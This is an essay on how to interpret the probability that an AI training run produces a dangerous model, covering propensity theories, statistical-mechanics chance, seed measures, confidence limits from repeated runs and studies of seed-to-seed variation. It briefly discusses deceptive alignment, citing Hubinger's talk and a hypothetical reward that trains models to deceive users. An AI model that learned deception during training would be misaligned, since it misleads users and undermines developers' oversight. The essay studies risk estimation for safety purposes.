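Paul Humphreys argued in 1985 that propensities cannot be probabilities at all, because probabilities can be turned around and tendencies cannot. The seeds of types A and B show how the argument works. Let a radioactive device draw the seed, with propensities of 0.2 for type A and 0.8 for type B. Then

P(D) = 0.2 × 0.13 + 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.026 + 0.024 = 0.05,

and by Bayes' theorem

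P(A | D) = P(D | A) × P(A) / P(D) = 0.026 / 0.05 = 0.52.

The axioms guarantee that this second number exists, and it is useful. An investigator who finds that the finished model is dangerous but has lost the record of the seed should be 52% confident that the seed was type A. P(D | A) = 0.13 makes sense as a propensity, since a run that starts from a type A seed may have some tendency to end in a dangerous model. But a dangerous model has no tendency of strength 0.52 to have had a type A seed, because the device drew the seed months before the model existed.

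In *Some Considerations on Conditional Chances*, Humphreys distinguishes three views of what value the backward propensity should have, if it has one. On the first, later events make no difference to the propensity of earlier ones, so the propensity for type A stays at 0.2 whatever the model turns out to be like. On the second, the type of seed is already settled by the time the model is finished, so the value is 0 or 1. On the third, a conditional propensity measures causal influence, so the value is 0 because effects do not influence their causes. All three views contradict Bayes' theorem, which gives 0.52.

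Miller replies that both events are still in the future when the propensity exists. At 9:00 the world has a propensity of 0.026 to develop in a way that includes both a type A seed and a dangerous model, and a propensity of 0.05 to develop in a way that includes a dangerous model. P(A | D) is the ratio of the two, and nothing has to work backwards in time. McCurdy gives a similar reply in *Humphrey's paradox and the interpretation of inverse conditional propensities* (1996). Humphreys objects that this keeps the mathematics but gives up conditional propensities. The ratio is between two tendencies of the world at 9:00, and is not itself a tendency for the seed or the model to affect the other. This loss seems small for the present purpose, because a developer wants to know P(D) before a run, and P(D) is unconditional.

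Gillies defends the long-run theory with the example of a factory in which one machine makes 800 frisbees a day, 1% of them defective, and another makes 200, 2% of them defective. On an average day, eight of the twelve defective frisbees come from the first machine. The propensity of a defective frisbee to have come from that machine is therefore 2/3, in the sense that if somebody picks one frisbee every day and keeps only the defective ones, the first machine will have made about two thirds of those kept. Likewise, in a thousand training runs with freshly drawn seeds, about fifty models would be dangerous, and about twenty-six of these would have had type A seeds. Humphreys objects that this makes the propensity relative to a class of cases, and propensities were supposed to avoid that.

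A more radical response is to change the mathematics. Fetzer and Donald Nute devised a "probabilistic causal calculus" for propensities, which differs considerably from Kolmogorov's. Alfréd Rényi's axioms, which take conditional probability as basic, are a milder alternative, since they do not imply that P(A | D) exists whenever P(D | A) does. Aidan Lyon points out that they still sometimes require a conditional probability for two events that have no propensity relation to each other. If propensities don't obey the usual rules, it is also no longer obvious that an engineer can calculate with the propensities of a run's parts in the usual way.

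*Conditional probabilities and Humphreys' Paradox* removes some of the confusion by distinguishing several uses of the notation P(A/B). It traces the paradox to mixing up two of them. In one, B is an event with a probability of its own, and in the other, B is only the set-up in which A has its probability. A training run with configuration c may have a propensity to produce a dangerous model, but this does not imply that the company has a propensity to choose c. Without a propensity for that choice, Bayes' theorem cannot be applied, and there is no propensity of c given D. The seed in the example is different because the set-up includes the device that draws it.

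Suárez accepts Humphreys's conclusion and separates propensity from probability. On his view, a propensity is a property of the set-up that explains the probabilities and shows itself in them. The 5% would then not be the propensity itself, but the set-up could still make the 5% true. The paradox shows that some legitimate probabilities are not tendencies, but it gives no reason to doubt that P(D) before the draw is a tendency.

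### Is there anything behind the word?

Eagle thinks that propensity theorists explain probability in much the way that a character in a Molière play explains why opium puts people to sleep, by saying it has a "dormitive virtue". If "propensity" only means whatever makes probability statements true, then frequentism is a propensity theory too, and we learn nothing about probability from the word. Anyone who means more by it needs to show that the property exists and explain why it obeys the axioms of probability. Patrick Suppes, who was sympathetic to propensities, doubts in *Some Further Remarks on Propensity* that any unified theory of them could have much depth, because the word covers very different cases even within classical mechanics.

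Rosenthal (2006), in *Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability*, tries to explain what a propensity is and finds each attempt circular. Fragility is the disposition to break when struck, so a propensity of 5% should also be a disposition to do something. If it is the disposition to yield dangerous models in about 5% of a long series of runs, the definition must add "with high probability", because the same set-up could yield a hundred harmless models in a row, with a probability of 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The definition then uses the concept it was meant to explain. If it is instead the disposition to yield a dangerous model on this occasion, the same problem arises, because the set-up does so only with a probability of 5%. Popper also compared propensities to forces, but the stronger of two opposed forces always wins, while the stronger of two propensities only wins more often,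 or with a higher probability.

A single-case propensity can be tested, despite the related complaint that it is untestable, because even one outcome can count for or against a hypothesis about it. Suárez is right that no sequence of outcomes, however long, conclusively refutes such a hypothesis, but conclusive refutation is too high a standard for a test. If the run produces a dangerous model, this favours a propensity of 5% over one of 1% by a factor of five. A harmless model favours 1% over 5% by a factor of only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. One harmless run is therefore almost no evidence about whether the propensity is 1% or 5%, which is probably the question the developer cares about.

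Other runs can help a developer estimate this run's propensity only if they have the same propensity or a related one. Colin Howson objects that a single-case theorist cannot say which runs do. The run's propensity depends on its complete situation, which no other run shares. To learn from earlier runs, the developer must decide which differences don't matter, the same decision she faced when choosing a reference class. Under the single-case theory, the run has a definite propensity without a reference class, but she still needs one to find out what that propensity is.

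Eagle's most serious objection concerns Salmon's third requirement, that probability should guide expectations. Two worlds could contain exactly the same events and differ only in their propensities. This run could have a 5% propensity for a dangerous outcome in one world and a 40% propensity in the other, yet produce the same harmless model in both. If propensity has so little connection with what happens, it is unclear why knowing it should make anybody more or less confident. The factor of five above already assumes that it should, because it treats a dangerous outcome as less surprising when its propensity is higher.

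Mellor and Lewis make the connection between chance and reasonable degrees of belief part of what an objective chance is. For Mellor, a propensity is a disposition of the set-up that warrants certain degrees of belief about the result. This explains why propensities obey the probability axioms, given that reasonable degrees of belief do. Rosenthal replies that we then learn hardly anything else about propensities, and that it remains mysterious how something in nature could make a degree of belief appropriate. *The propensity theory* (2007) also starts from decisions, and combines propensities with Judea Pearl's models of causation to deal with both Humphreys's paradox and the reference class problem. To build a causal model of a training run, a developer would at least have to state which features she thinks affect the outcome.

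The charge of emptiness has a partial answer when a run's seed comes from a radioactive source, because the formula for P(D) divides the claim into two parts. The first is about the device, and physicists have a detailed theory of radioactive decay and can record millions of decays. The second is about which seeds T turns into dangerous models, and it involves no chance. Investigating it is expensive because it means training with other seeds, but "5% of seeds are dangerous under c" is as definite as any statement about a large table of numbers. The original run's propensity has a value even if nobody repeats the run. It is still unexplained why a propensity of 1/2 for a decay should make anyone 50% confident that the decay will happen, but every physicist who uses quantum mechanics faces the same problem.

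If a run uses a typed-in seed and exact arithmetic, its propensity for D is 0 or 1 once the staff have entered the seed. On this account, the 5% can then only be somebody's degree of belief or a fact about a type of run. Eagle thinks this result counts against propensities more than against the 5%. By the same reasoning, every outcome of a coin toss or roulette spin would have probability 0 or 1 if classical physics were true. The reasoning would also rule out the probabilities in classical statistical mechanics, which assigns values strictly between 0 and 1 to the behaviour of gases whose molecules follow deterministic laws. Those probabilities predict and explain the behaviour of real gases very well, so they are hard to dismiss as fictions.

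## How a deterministic process can have chances

Statistical mechanics gets its probabilities from a measure on initial conditions, and the same device can give any deterministic process a probability between 0 and 1. Let x be the initial condition of the process, such as the speed of a spinning wheel or the starting weights of a network, and suppose that x determines the outcome. If μ is a probability measure on the possible initial conditions, then

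P(D) = μ(the set of all x that lead to D).

This formula is compatible with determinism, but it derives the probability of D from μ, so we still need to explain where μ comes from. According to the method of arbitrary functions, the choice of μ hardly matters as long as μ is fairly smooth. On the best-system account, μ belongs to the best summary of everything that ever happens. Defenders of typicality use μ only to distinguish overwhelmingly large sets of initial conditions from tiny ones.

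### The wheel of fortune

Johannes von Kries had the basic idea of the method of arbitrary functions in 1886. If a roulette wheel has equal and extremely narrow black and white compartments, the ball should be about as likely to stop in one compartment as in its neighbour, so black and white should be equally probable. He gave no precise proof, as *On error operators related to the arbitrary functions principle* (2013) notes. Henri Poincaré supplied one, and Eberhard Hopf later connected it with the general theory of dynamical systems. According to *Poincaré's Odds* (2012), Poincaré wanted to show that the initial distribution need not be known, because it disappears from the final result. It can therefore be an "arbitrary function".

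Consider a wheel with equal red and black sections and a fixed pointer, and suppose that only the initial speed x affects where it stops. As x increases, the outcome alternates between red and black. Suppose each range of speeds that gives a single color has the same width d, with red from 0 to d, black from d to 2d, and so on. Let f be the probability density of the speed, and let V be the total variation of f, the sum of all its rises and falls. If f climbs from zero to a single peak and falls back to zero, V is twice the height of the peak. The probability of red differs from 1/2 by at most Vd/2.

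1. Choose a number u between 0 and d. The speeds u, u + d, u + 2d, u + 3d and so on lie in red, black, red and black stripes in turn.
2. Let S(u) = [f(u) − f(u + d)] + [f(u + 2d) − f(u + 3d)] + … Each bracket is a change in f between a red speed and the next black one. These changes happen over separate intervals, so their sizes add up to at most V.
3. Integrating S(u) from u = 0 to u = d gives the area under f over the red stripes minus the area over the black ones, which is P(red) − P(black). Since S(u) is never larger than V in size, |P(red) − P(black)| ≤ Vd.
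4. P(red) and P(black) add up to 1, so P(red) − 1/2 is half of P(red) − P(black). Therefore |P(red) − 1/2| ≤ Vd/2.

Suppose a croupier's speeds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 revolution per second, and the stripes are 0.02 wide. The peak of the density is about 0.4, so V is about 0.8 and the bound is 0.8 × 0.02/2 = 0.008. The probability of red is therefore between 49.2% and 50.8%, whatever the croupier's average speed. If the standard deviation is only 0.1, V is about 8 and the range widens to 42–58%. If it is 0.01, the bound is 0.8, which doesn't rule out any probability of red. A croupier that skilled could aim for the middle of a red stripe and get red more than two-thirds of the time.

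The argument thus needs outcomes that alternate finely (a small d) and a density that isn't too jagged (a small V). It fails completely without the second condition. Suppose the speeds are spread evenly over fifty red stripes, with none in the black stripes between them. The density then jumps from 0 to 1 and back fifty times, so V is 100, and red is certain. *Less is Different* (2011) points out more generally that, however many sections the wheel has, we can choose a density that makes red as probable as we like.

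Von Mises proved a theorem that implies the same bound in *Note on Deduced Probability Distributions* (1938), and applied the idea to a ball rolling round a circular channel. If friction is constant and all initial speeds that give between 8.1 and 12.1 turns are equally probable, the ball has a 50.6% chance of stopping in one half of the circle and a 49.4% chance of stopping in the other. He thought this gap of 1.2 percentage points was too large for a fair game, and suspected that something else makes real games more even.

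The outcomes do not need equal shares. Suppose they repeat in cycles of length L, and D takes up a share q of each cycle. A result that Wójcik (2013) proves in *How fast increasing powers of a continuous random variable converge to Benford's law* implies that

|P(D) − q| ≤ VL/4.

With L = 2d and q = 1/2, this is the bound for the wheel. If D takes up 5% of each cycle, V is 0.8, and L is 0.04, then P(D) lies between 4.2% and 5.8%.

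### Where a smooth density comes from

On a real wheel the stripes become narrower at higher speeds. Hopf proved that if the whole density shifts towards higher and higher speeds, the distribution of the wheel's final position approaches uniformity, whatever the density's shape. Michael Strevens, in *Probability Out Of Determinism*, objects that people never spin a wheel beyond a certain speed, so its behaviour at unlimited speeds is irrelevant to what happens in a casino.

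The smoothness must therefore have another source. If it belongs to a physical probability distribution over speeds, we have explained one probability by another. Strevens uses facts about frequencies instead. On his account, an outcome of a process has probability p if

1. every small (but not too small) range of initial conditions contains the same share p of conditions that lead to the outcome;
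2. the actual initial conditions in nearly all long series of trials on systems of the same type have a smooth distribution;
3. this smoothness is robust, so that it would also have held in nearly all the series that people could have carried out but did not.

He calls the first property microconstancy and the share p the strike ratio. The definition does not include the outcome's frequency, so a lucky series of harmless runs would not lower the probability of D. Applying the definition to a training run still requires deciding which other runs are of the same type. But this choice matters less than it did for frequentists, because p comes from the dynamics, and any group of runs with smoothly distributed initial conditions gives the same p.

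Strevens is also willing to drop the second clause. Heads could then have a probability in a world with only twenty coin tosses, as long as there were many occasions when somebody could have tossed one. This would suit a frontier run, though he warns that such a probability may not help predict or explain anything.

The words "nearly all" in the third clause require another measure, over the ways history could have gone differently. Strevens uses the standard measures of quantities such as time and distance because he thinks they match our use of the word "likely". Wolfgang Schwarz makes a related complaint that Strevens, in his book *Bigger than Chaos*, takes a measure over initial states as given without saying what it represents.

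Wayne Myrvold bases the density on what people can reasonably believe. Reasonable people may disagree about how fast the croupier will spin the wheel, but hardly anyone has grounds for thinking a speed in one narrow stripe much more likely than a speed in the next. Their credences about the speed are therefore smooth, and the physics of the wheel turns these different credences into nearly the same credence in red. *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance* also starts from reasonable credences. Chloé de Canson, cited in *Quantum Probability via the Method of Arbitrary Functions* (2024), doubts that the method gives objective enough probabilities. Her doubt seems less troubling where all reasonable credences lead to almost the same number, since it then matters little whose we use.

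### Whether training resembles the wheel

Training software usually draws the starting weights from a smooth distribution specified in the code, such as a bell curve for each weight, so developers know the intended distribution better than a casino knows the distribution of its croupier's spin speeds. Training can also be very sensitive to the starting weights, much as the wheel is sensitive to its initial speed. But two runs can end with quite different weights and still give the same result for D. Suppose the reward in configuration c teaches every model to deceive its users. A tiny change to the starting weights may then alter nearly every number in the finished model, but the model is dangerous either way, and P(D) is 1.

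It is not enough either that some starting weights lead to D and others do not. In the earlier example, type A seeds give starting weights with an unusual feature, and 13% of them lead to a dangerous model, compared with 3% of type B seeds. If μ gives type A a weight of a, then

P(D) = 0.13a + 0.03(1 − a) = 0.03 + 0.1a.

P(D) is 5% if a is 0.2 and 8% if a is 0.5, so it depends on a even if dangerous and harmless outcomes alternate very finely within each type. The wheel argument works only if the share of dangerous outcomes is the same in both types.

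A researcher could look for this property in a small model. She would train from many starting points close to one another, record the share of runs in which D occurs, and repeat this in other regions of the space of weights. If the share was about 5% in every region, any reasonably smooth distribution of starting weights would also give about 5%, and she could attribute this number to the training procedure. To tell a share of 3% from one of 13% with any confidence, she would need roughly a hundred runs in each region, which nobody could afford for a frontier model.

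Staff decisions resemble the wheel even less. Suppose a laboratory must choose between two reward schemes, one that leads to D with every seed and one that never does. The possible states of the world before the decision then need not alternate finely between those that lead to D and those that don't. Two reasonable people might disagree about which scheme the staff will choose, and the dynamics of training would not bring their credences in D closer together.

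### Chance as part of the best summary

David Lewis thought of the laws of nature as a summary of everything that happens. A theory that listed every particular fact in the history of the world, past and future, would be enormously long, so a short theory has to leave most of them out. The laws belong to the theory, or "system", that best balances simplicity against strength, meaning how informative it is. If a system includes probabilities, its fit with the facts also counts, and it fits better the more probable it makes them. The chances are the probabilities that the best system assigns.

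The mathematician John Kerrich tossed a coin 10,000 times and got 5,067 heads. A list of all the results would be accurate but long. Among systems that give every toss the same probability of heads, the one that uses 0.5067 fits best. It makes the actual sequence about 2.5 times as probable as 0.5 does. But 0.5 is simpler and works for other coins, so it would probably be part of the best system. The chance of heads would then be 0.5, even though the frequency was 0.5067.

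On this account, an event can have a chance even if nobody repeats it, because the summary can cover it together with events of other kinds. A rule that relates D to the scale of a run and the type of reward might summarise thousands of runs well, and it would also assign a chance to a run at a scale nobody tries again. Roman Frigg and Carl Hoefer allow such rules, stated in the terms of chemistry, genetics or meteorology, to compete for a place in the best system alongside the rules of microphysics. Extending this to machine learning seems natural.

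Lewis thought that there are no chances between 0 and 1 in a deterministic world, but David Albert and Barry Loewer extended his account to such worlds with a system they call the Mentaculus. As Hubert describes it, the system combines the deterministic laws of physics, the statement that the universe began in a special state of low entropy, and a probability distribution over the exact initial conditions compatible with that state. Together these are supposed to give a probability to every statement about the physical history of the world, including the statement that France would retain the football World Cup in 2022.

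To find the chance of D at a given time, we would take all the microscopic states compatible with the world's large-scale state at that time and its low-entropy beginning, and calculate what share of them lead to D. Suppose that an engineer types in the seed for a sealed, exact run at 9:01. At 9:00 the large-scale facts do not determine what she will type, because they do not specify every molecule in her brain. The chance of D can therefore lie between 0 and 1, although the propensity in a deterministic world would already be 0 or 1. By 9:02 the seed is on the screen, so it is part of the large-scale state and the chance is 0 or 1. In practice nobody can do the calculation for 9:00, so a developer would have to guess which seeds people type and what those seeds lead to.

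There is no agreed way to weigh simplicity, strength and fit against one another, so it is unclear whether a 2.5-fold improvement in fit justifies three more decimal places. Simplicity also depends on the language. A language with a single word for "exactly like the actual history of the world" could state a perfect theory in one sentence. Lewis therefore required the system to use words for natural properties, such as mass and charge, but "dangerous model" is hardly a natural property. He also hoped that one system would be clearly best by any reasonable standard. This is plausible for physics, which has an enormous number of facts to summarise. But with the invented figures given earlier, 2 dangerous outcomes in a laboratory's 50 runs and 3 in 10 runs at a new scale, a summary that groups the next run with the laboratory's other runs may do about as well as one that groups it by scale.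 Choosing between them would then raise the reference class problem again, this time as a problem about simplicity.

It is also unclear what such a chance implies about the event itself. Hubert imagines two coins, with chances of heads of 0.4 and 0.6, that are each tossed once and then destroyed. Loewer can say that the numbers are part of the best system and that, by the Principal Principle, we should bet accordingly. Hubert replies that unless the numbers also describe something physical about the two tosses, we have no basis for adjusting our beliefs. A defender could answer that someone who follows the best system across many events will bet fairly well, because the system has to fit what happens. That seems right, but it is very close to Reichenbach's justification for posits, and it offers little reassurance to a laboratory that may not survive one bad outcome.

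### "Nearly all" initial conditions

Ludwig Boltzmann explained the behaviour of gases by arguing that exceptions to it are extremely rare. If each of 100 molecules is independently as likely to be in the left half of a box as in the right, the probability that all of them are on the left is 2^−100, or about 8 × 10^−31. Real gases contain far more molecules, so the probability is even smaller. A behaviour is typical if nearly all initial conditions lead to it.

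To define "nearly all", physicists represent the exact state of N particles as a point in phase space. Each particle has three coordinates for position and three for momentum, so phase space has 6N dimensions. Let λ be a measure on this space with a total weight of 1. A behaviour is typical if the initial conditions that lead to it have a measure of at least 1 − ε, where ε is a very small number that depends on the application.

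The usual choice for λ is the Liouville measure, which is ordinary volume in phase space. It is attractive mainly because the laws of classical mechanics conserve it. If every state in a region evolves for an hour, the region may stretch into long threads, but its volume stays the same. A set that is negligible at noon is therefore still negligible at one o'clock. If the measure changed over time, the same collection of histories could be typical when measured at one moment and exceptional when measured at another. But the Liouville measure is not the only conserved measure, since volume weighted by some function of the total energy is also conserved.

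Hubert thinks the exact choice of measure hardly matters, because any measure that is absolutely continuous with respect to the Liouville measure, meaning that it gives no weight to sets of zero volume, will pick out the same behaviour as typical. This is correct if the exceptions have exactly zero volume. But if their volume is small and positive, some absolutely continuous measure puts all its weight on them. We therefore need to limit how far the rival measures depart from volume, much as the wheel argument needed a limit on V. If no region gets more than K times its Liouville weight, exceptions with a Liouville measure of ε get at most Kε. With ε = 10^−30 and K equal to a million, this bound is 10^−24. With ε = 1% and K = 10, it is 10%, which is not negligible.

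Sheldon Goldstein, whom Hubert quotes, argues that typicality is a cruder notion than probability. A measure of typicality only has to determine which sets are small enough to ignore. It need not be additive, and the difference between 1/2 and 3/4 has no significance. If Goldstein is right, typicality alone cannot give a training run a 5% probability of D. At most, it can classify D as typical, its absence as typical, or neither as typical. Hubert's definition in terms of long series does yield intermediate probabilities, but he accepts that it gives no physical probability to a single case.

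Typicality is also hard to apply to training because gradient descent does not conserve volume in weight space. Suppose a network has a single weight w and a loss of kw²/2. The gradient is kw, so each step with learning rate η multiplies the weight by 1 − ηk. If ηk is 0.1, every interval of weights shrinks by a tenth at each step, and after fifty steps it has about 0.5% of its original length. The usual argument for the Liouville measure therefore doesn't carry over to volume in weight space. The computers running the training do have a phase space, but nobody can say which regions of it correspond to a dangerous model.

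A strong enough claim about typicality could still be useful. If all but one in 10^30 starting points led to harmless models, a developer would not need to know much about how the software draws the starting point. But if only 95% did, there would be far too many exceptions to ignore.

### Whether these numbers are chances

Many philosophers accept that these methods give useful numbers but deny that the numbers are chances. Jonathan Schaffer defended this view in 2007 by listing the roles that chance should play. *Emergent Chance* (List and Pivato, 2015) adapts his list. Learning the chance of an event should guide our credence in that event. Only events that are still possible, given the past, can have a chance above 0, and only future events can have a chance strictly between 0 and 1. Exact duplicates of an experiment should have the same chances. The laws of nature should determine chances,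 and causes should normally raise the chances of their effects.

In a deterministic world, the complete past allows only one future, so these conditions rule out every chance except 0 and 1, as the earlier argument did for propensities. The Principal Principle leads to the same result if information about the past is always admissible, because someone who knew the laws and the entire past could be certain whether D will happen.

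Loewer and Luke Glynn reply that chance depends on the level of description. A coin can have a chance of 1/2 of landing heads given its large-scale state, even if its microscopic state determines the result. They hold that microscopic information is inadmissible when we apply the Principal Principle to large-scale chances. List and Pivato agree that chance depends on the level but think this reply is vulnerable, because a critic can say that we are still talking about microscopic histories and that the 1/2 only expresses our ignorance of which one is actual.

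Their own solution changes the set of possible histories. Suppose a system's exact state is a number s from 0 to 1, and a deterministic rule changes s at each step to 2s if it is at most 1/2, and to 2 − 2s if it is larger. A coarser description records only A when s is at most 1/2 and B when it is larger. Starting from 1/7, the exact states are 1/7, 2/7, 4/7, 6/7, 2/7, 4/7 and so on, and the coarse history begins A, A, B, B, A, B. Every sequence of As and Bs is possible for some initial state, so any coarse history so far can continue with either letter. At this level the system is indeterministic, and all the roles on the list can be filled. List and Pivato regard it as a category mistake to object that the exact value of s settles the next letter, because exact values do not exist in the coarse description.

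This allows chances but does not determine their values, which have to come from a measure on the initial states. The initial states that produce a given sequence of t letters form an interval of length 1/2^t, so if we measure by length, the letters behave like tosses of a fair coin. List and Pivato call this choice natural because of its symmetry, but they concede that other chances would also satisfy the requirements.

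For a training run, the coarse description might consist of the loss curve, the test scores and the engineers' notes, but not the individual weights. Two runs could match in all these respects up to step 100,000 and then differ in whether they end in D, so the chance of D at that point could be 5% even if T is deterministic. But the notes usually include the seed. If they also contain the full configuration of a sealed, exact run, the coarse history already determines the result, although nobody can work it out without doing the training. To keep the 5%, we have to choose a description that omits the seed.

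List and Pivato hold that there can be objective chances relative to a level of description even if we chose that level only because we lack information or computing power. They count a probability as purely epistemic if it becomes 0 or 1 once we add the complete history up to now, described at the same level. The 5% is therefore epistemic even before the run if the description includes the seed and configuration, but it may be a chance if the description omits the seed. After the run, a developer who has not yet tested the model is more like the onlooker in List and Pivato's version of a dice example. A gambler has just thrown two dice behind a barrier, and the onlooker's credence in a double one is still 1/36, although the chance of that result is already 0 or 1.

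## What random seeds make random, and what repeated runs show

A description of a training run that omits the seed leaves open the definite question of how many of the possible seeds for that configuration lead to a dangerous outcome.

### A measure with a mechanism behind it

The seed measure is the probability distribution over outcomes that comes from drawing seeds at random while the configuration stays fixed. If every seed has the same weight, the probability of a dangerous outcome is

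P(D | c) = (number of seeds s for which T(s, c) is dangerous) / (number of possible seeds).

With 64-bit seeds, a value of 5% means that about 9 × 10^17 of them lead to D.

This is the clearest case of a probability whose weighting comes from a mechanism. The training code specifies how a seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data, and anyone with access can read it, whereas philosophers can dispute which measure belongs on the initial conditions of the universe. The code leaves open only how the seed itself is chosen, and a laboratory can settle that with almost no effort by taking 64 bits from a physical source of noise. If the source is radioactive and favours no seed, P(D | c) is also the propensity for D just before the draw.

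If someone chooses 42 as the seed, P(D | c) is no longer the chance of anything, but it is still a sensible credence for someone who knows nothing specific about 42. The pseudorandom generator scrambles its input, so seeds 42 and 43 give unrelated sequences, and nobody has a reason to think that popular numbers lead to dangerous models more often than unpopular ones. This reasoning does not apply to the frequency of D in a series of runs that all use 42.

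Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, also assume that an architecture and a training procedure together induce a distribution over finished models, and treat models with different seeds as samples from it. The definition of a sample depends on what s includes. In reinforcement learning, the software also draws random numbers when the model attempts its tasks, so a seed measure for the whole run must include those draws.

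### What a series of harmless runs rules out

Nobody can try 10^19 seeds, so P(D | c) has to come from a sample. Suppose that a developer carries out n runs with independently drawn seeds and the same c, and that the true share of dangerous seeds is p. The probability that all n runs are harmless is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

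| Runs, all harmless | Upper 95% limit on the share of dangerous seeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For large n the limit is close to 3/n. The 95% means that if the share is above the limit, n runs with no dangerous outcome would occur less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the share has a 95% probability of being below the limit, since that probability would also depend on what the developer believed beforehand. A single dangerous outcome among fifty runs raises the limit from 5.8% to about 9.1%.

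One harmless run therefore excludes only shares above 95%. The developer in the earlier example, with forty harmless runs, could exclude shares above 7.2% if all forty had used the same configuration as the next run, but real developers change the configuration nearly every time.

### High and low path dependence

These limits assume nothing about how alike the runs are. If seeds make little difference to the finished model, we can learn far more from one run than the table suggests. AI safety researchers usually call this issue path dependence, the degree to which the finished model depends on accidents and small changes during training.

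Evan Hubinger described two extremes of path dependence in a talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). When path dependence is high, runs with the same set-up can end in very different models, because each thing a network learns affects what it can easily learn next. When it is low, all runs converge on essentially the same solution, the simplest one that fits the data, whatever happened early on.

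Hubinger found evidence for both high and low path dependence. When researchers fine-tuned the language model BERT repeatedly on the same data, the resulting models sometimes generalised in completely different ways. In reinforcement learning, the same set-up can succeed in one run and learn almost nothing in another. As evidence for low path dependence, he cited a comparison of gradient descent with random sampling of networks, and "grokking", in which a network fails at an arithmetic task for a long time and then learns the exact algorithm. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence, but allowed that the truth could lie in between.

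With no path dependence, every seed gives the same result for D, so P(D | c) is 0 or 1. With high path dependence, it can have any value. Suppose one engineer is sure that 5% of seeds produce a dangerous model, while a colleague is sure that either all seeds do or none do, and gives "all" a credence of 5%. Both are 5% confident that the next run will produce a dangerous model. If a run with the same configuration and a fresh seed then turns out harmless, the first engineer stays at 5% and the colleague drops to 0. A dangerous model can be just as probable in advance when path dependence is low, but the uncertainty is then about the configuration rather than the seed, and another run can remove it.

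"Path dependence" covers several properties that need not occur together. Models may differ between seeds, or they may differ only after a small change to c, which the seed measure does not capture. They may vary smoothly or fall into separate clusters. A checkpoint from the middle of training may or may not predict what the finished model will be like. High path dependence of this last kind would help a developer because early test results would tend to stay valid, whereas under low path dependence a late reorganisation of the network could invalidate them. However, high path dependence would also mean that a laboratory copying another's safe recipe could end up with an unsafe model.

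Finding out whether a given training procedure has these properties requires repeated runs. Most repetitions so far have measured capability.

### Repeated runs that measure capability

For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. At each size, they added nine runs with different seeds to the one existing run, for a total of 45 new runs, and kept the data, code and hyperparameters the same. The seeds controlled the starting weights and which data went into each batch.

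At each model size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds, and the models went through the same training phases at about the same steps. They agreed less on individual answers. Cohen's kappa measures this agreement, with 1 meaning that two models always give the same answer and 0 meaning that they agree no more often than they would by chance. It peaked at about 0.7 after 1,000 of the 143,000 steps, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. Two models can evidently reach the same score with different sets of correct answers.

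The only outliers were two of the ten runs at the largest size. Their loss spiked and their accuracy dropped. This gives a crude estimate of the share of bad seeds, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 56%. Statistics of the weights were abnormal in these two runs long before the accuracy was, but van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 steps, more than four fifths of the training, to forecast the final accuracy reliably. Engineers who reacted to loss spikes as the K2 Team did might have rescued both runs. The share of bad seeds therefore depends on the rule for intervening, which is part of c.

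Fehlauer and colleagues took five of the ten seeds at each size and compared the models' predictions for the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p, q) = the sum over all tokens x of p(x) · log(p(x)/q(x)),

where p and q are the two models' probabilities. It is 0 if the predictions coincide. The models first grew more alike, as all of them learned how common each word is. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they moved apart, as each began to use context in its own way, even though all of them were getting better at prediction. After that they slowly converged again, and the larger models did so faster. The smallest models ended up about as different from one another as they had been at the start.

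That suggests path dependence falls with size, at least for ordinary text. But for rare words, the final models differed from each other more than the untrained ones did. An average over ordinary text can hide large differences in unusual situations, and many dangerous dispositions would show only there.

Test scores also seem fairly stable across seeds in larger models. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports reinforcement learning on programming tasks with three seeds per setting. The standard deviation of the success rate was about half a percentage point or less for models with 32 billion weights, and 0.7 to 1.0 points for models with 7 billion. But in the fine-tuning experiments of *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between seeds was about twice the sampling error that people usually report, which reflects only the limited number of test questions.

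A standard deviation is a poor summary if the runs fall into two groups. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) used enough seeds to see the whole distribution. They trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds at each network size. They did something similar for counting, with 250 seeds. At many sizes the results had two peaks. Some networks had learned a method that carried over to longer numbers, some had not, and few were in between.

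As the networks grew, the share of successful seeds mostly rose gradually, while the most common score jumped abruptly from low to high. Someone who trains one network per size sees only the jump. This matters for D. Suppose the share of dangerous seeds is 1%, 5%, 20% and 60% at four successive sizes, and a developer does one run at each. The probability that the first three are all harmless is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.80, or about 75%. The developer would then probably see a dangerous model at the fourth size and think the danger had first appeared there, although the share of dangerous seeds had been rising with each size.

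Training hundreds of large models was too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it. They took Qwen2.5, a finished language model from the company Alibaba, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, and resumed training on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. For the version with half a billion weights, the results depended on the share of multiple-choice questions:

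- At 5%, most of the models could not handle the question format at all.
- At 10%, they split into one cluster that still failed and one that had learned the format.
- Above 20%, all 80 learned it.

The version with 1.5 billion weights learned the format with all 80 seeds at 10%. Most of the network was the same each time, so these experiments probably understate how much a full run could vary.

Their grammar experiment is the closest to the problem of hidden dispositions. Small networks learned to turn English statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct rule, based on sentence structure, and a cruder one based on word order. Only new sentences could reveal which rule a network had learned. Across 80 seeds, most six-layer networks always followed the correct rule, but some always followed the crude one. In the experiment with Qwen2.5, the distribution of ordinary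 training loss across the 80 seeds had a single smooth peak, while the distribution of test results had two. A developer who watches only the loss may therefore be unable to tell which group a run belongs to.

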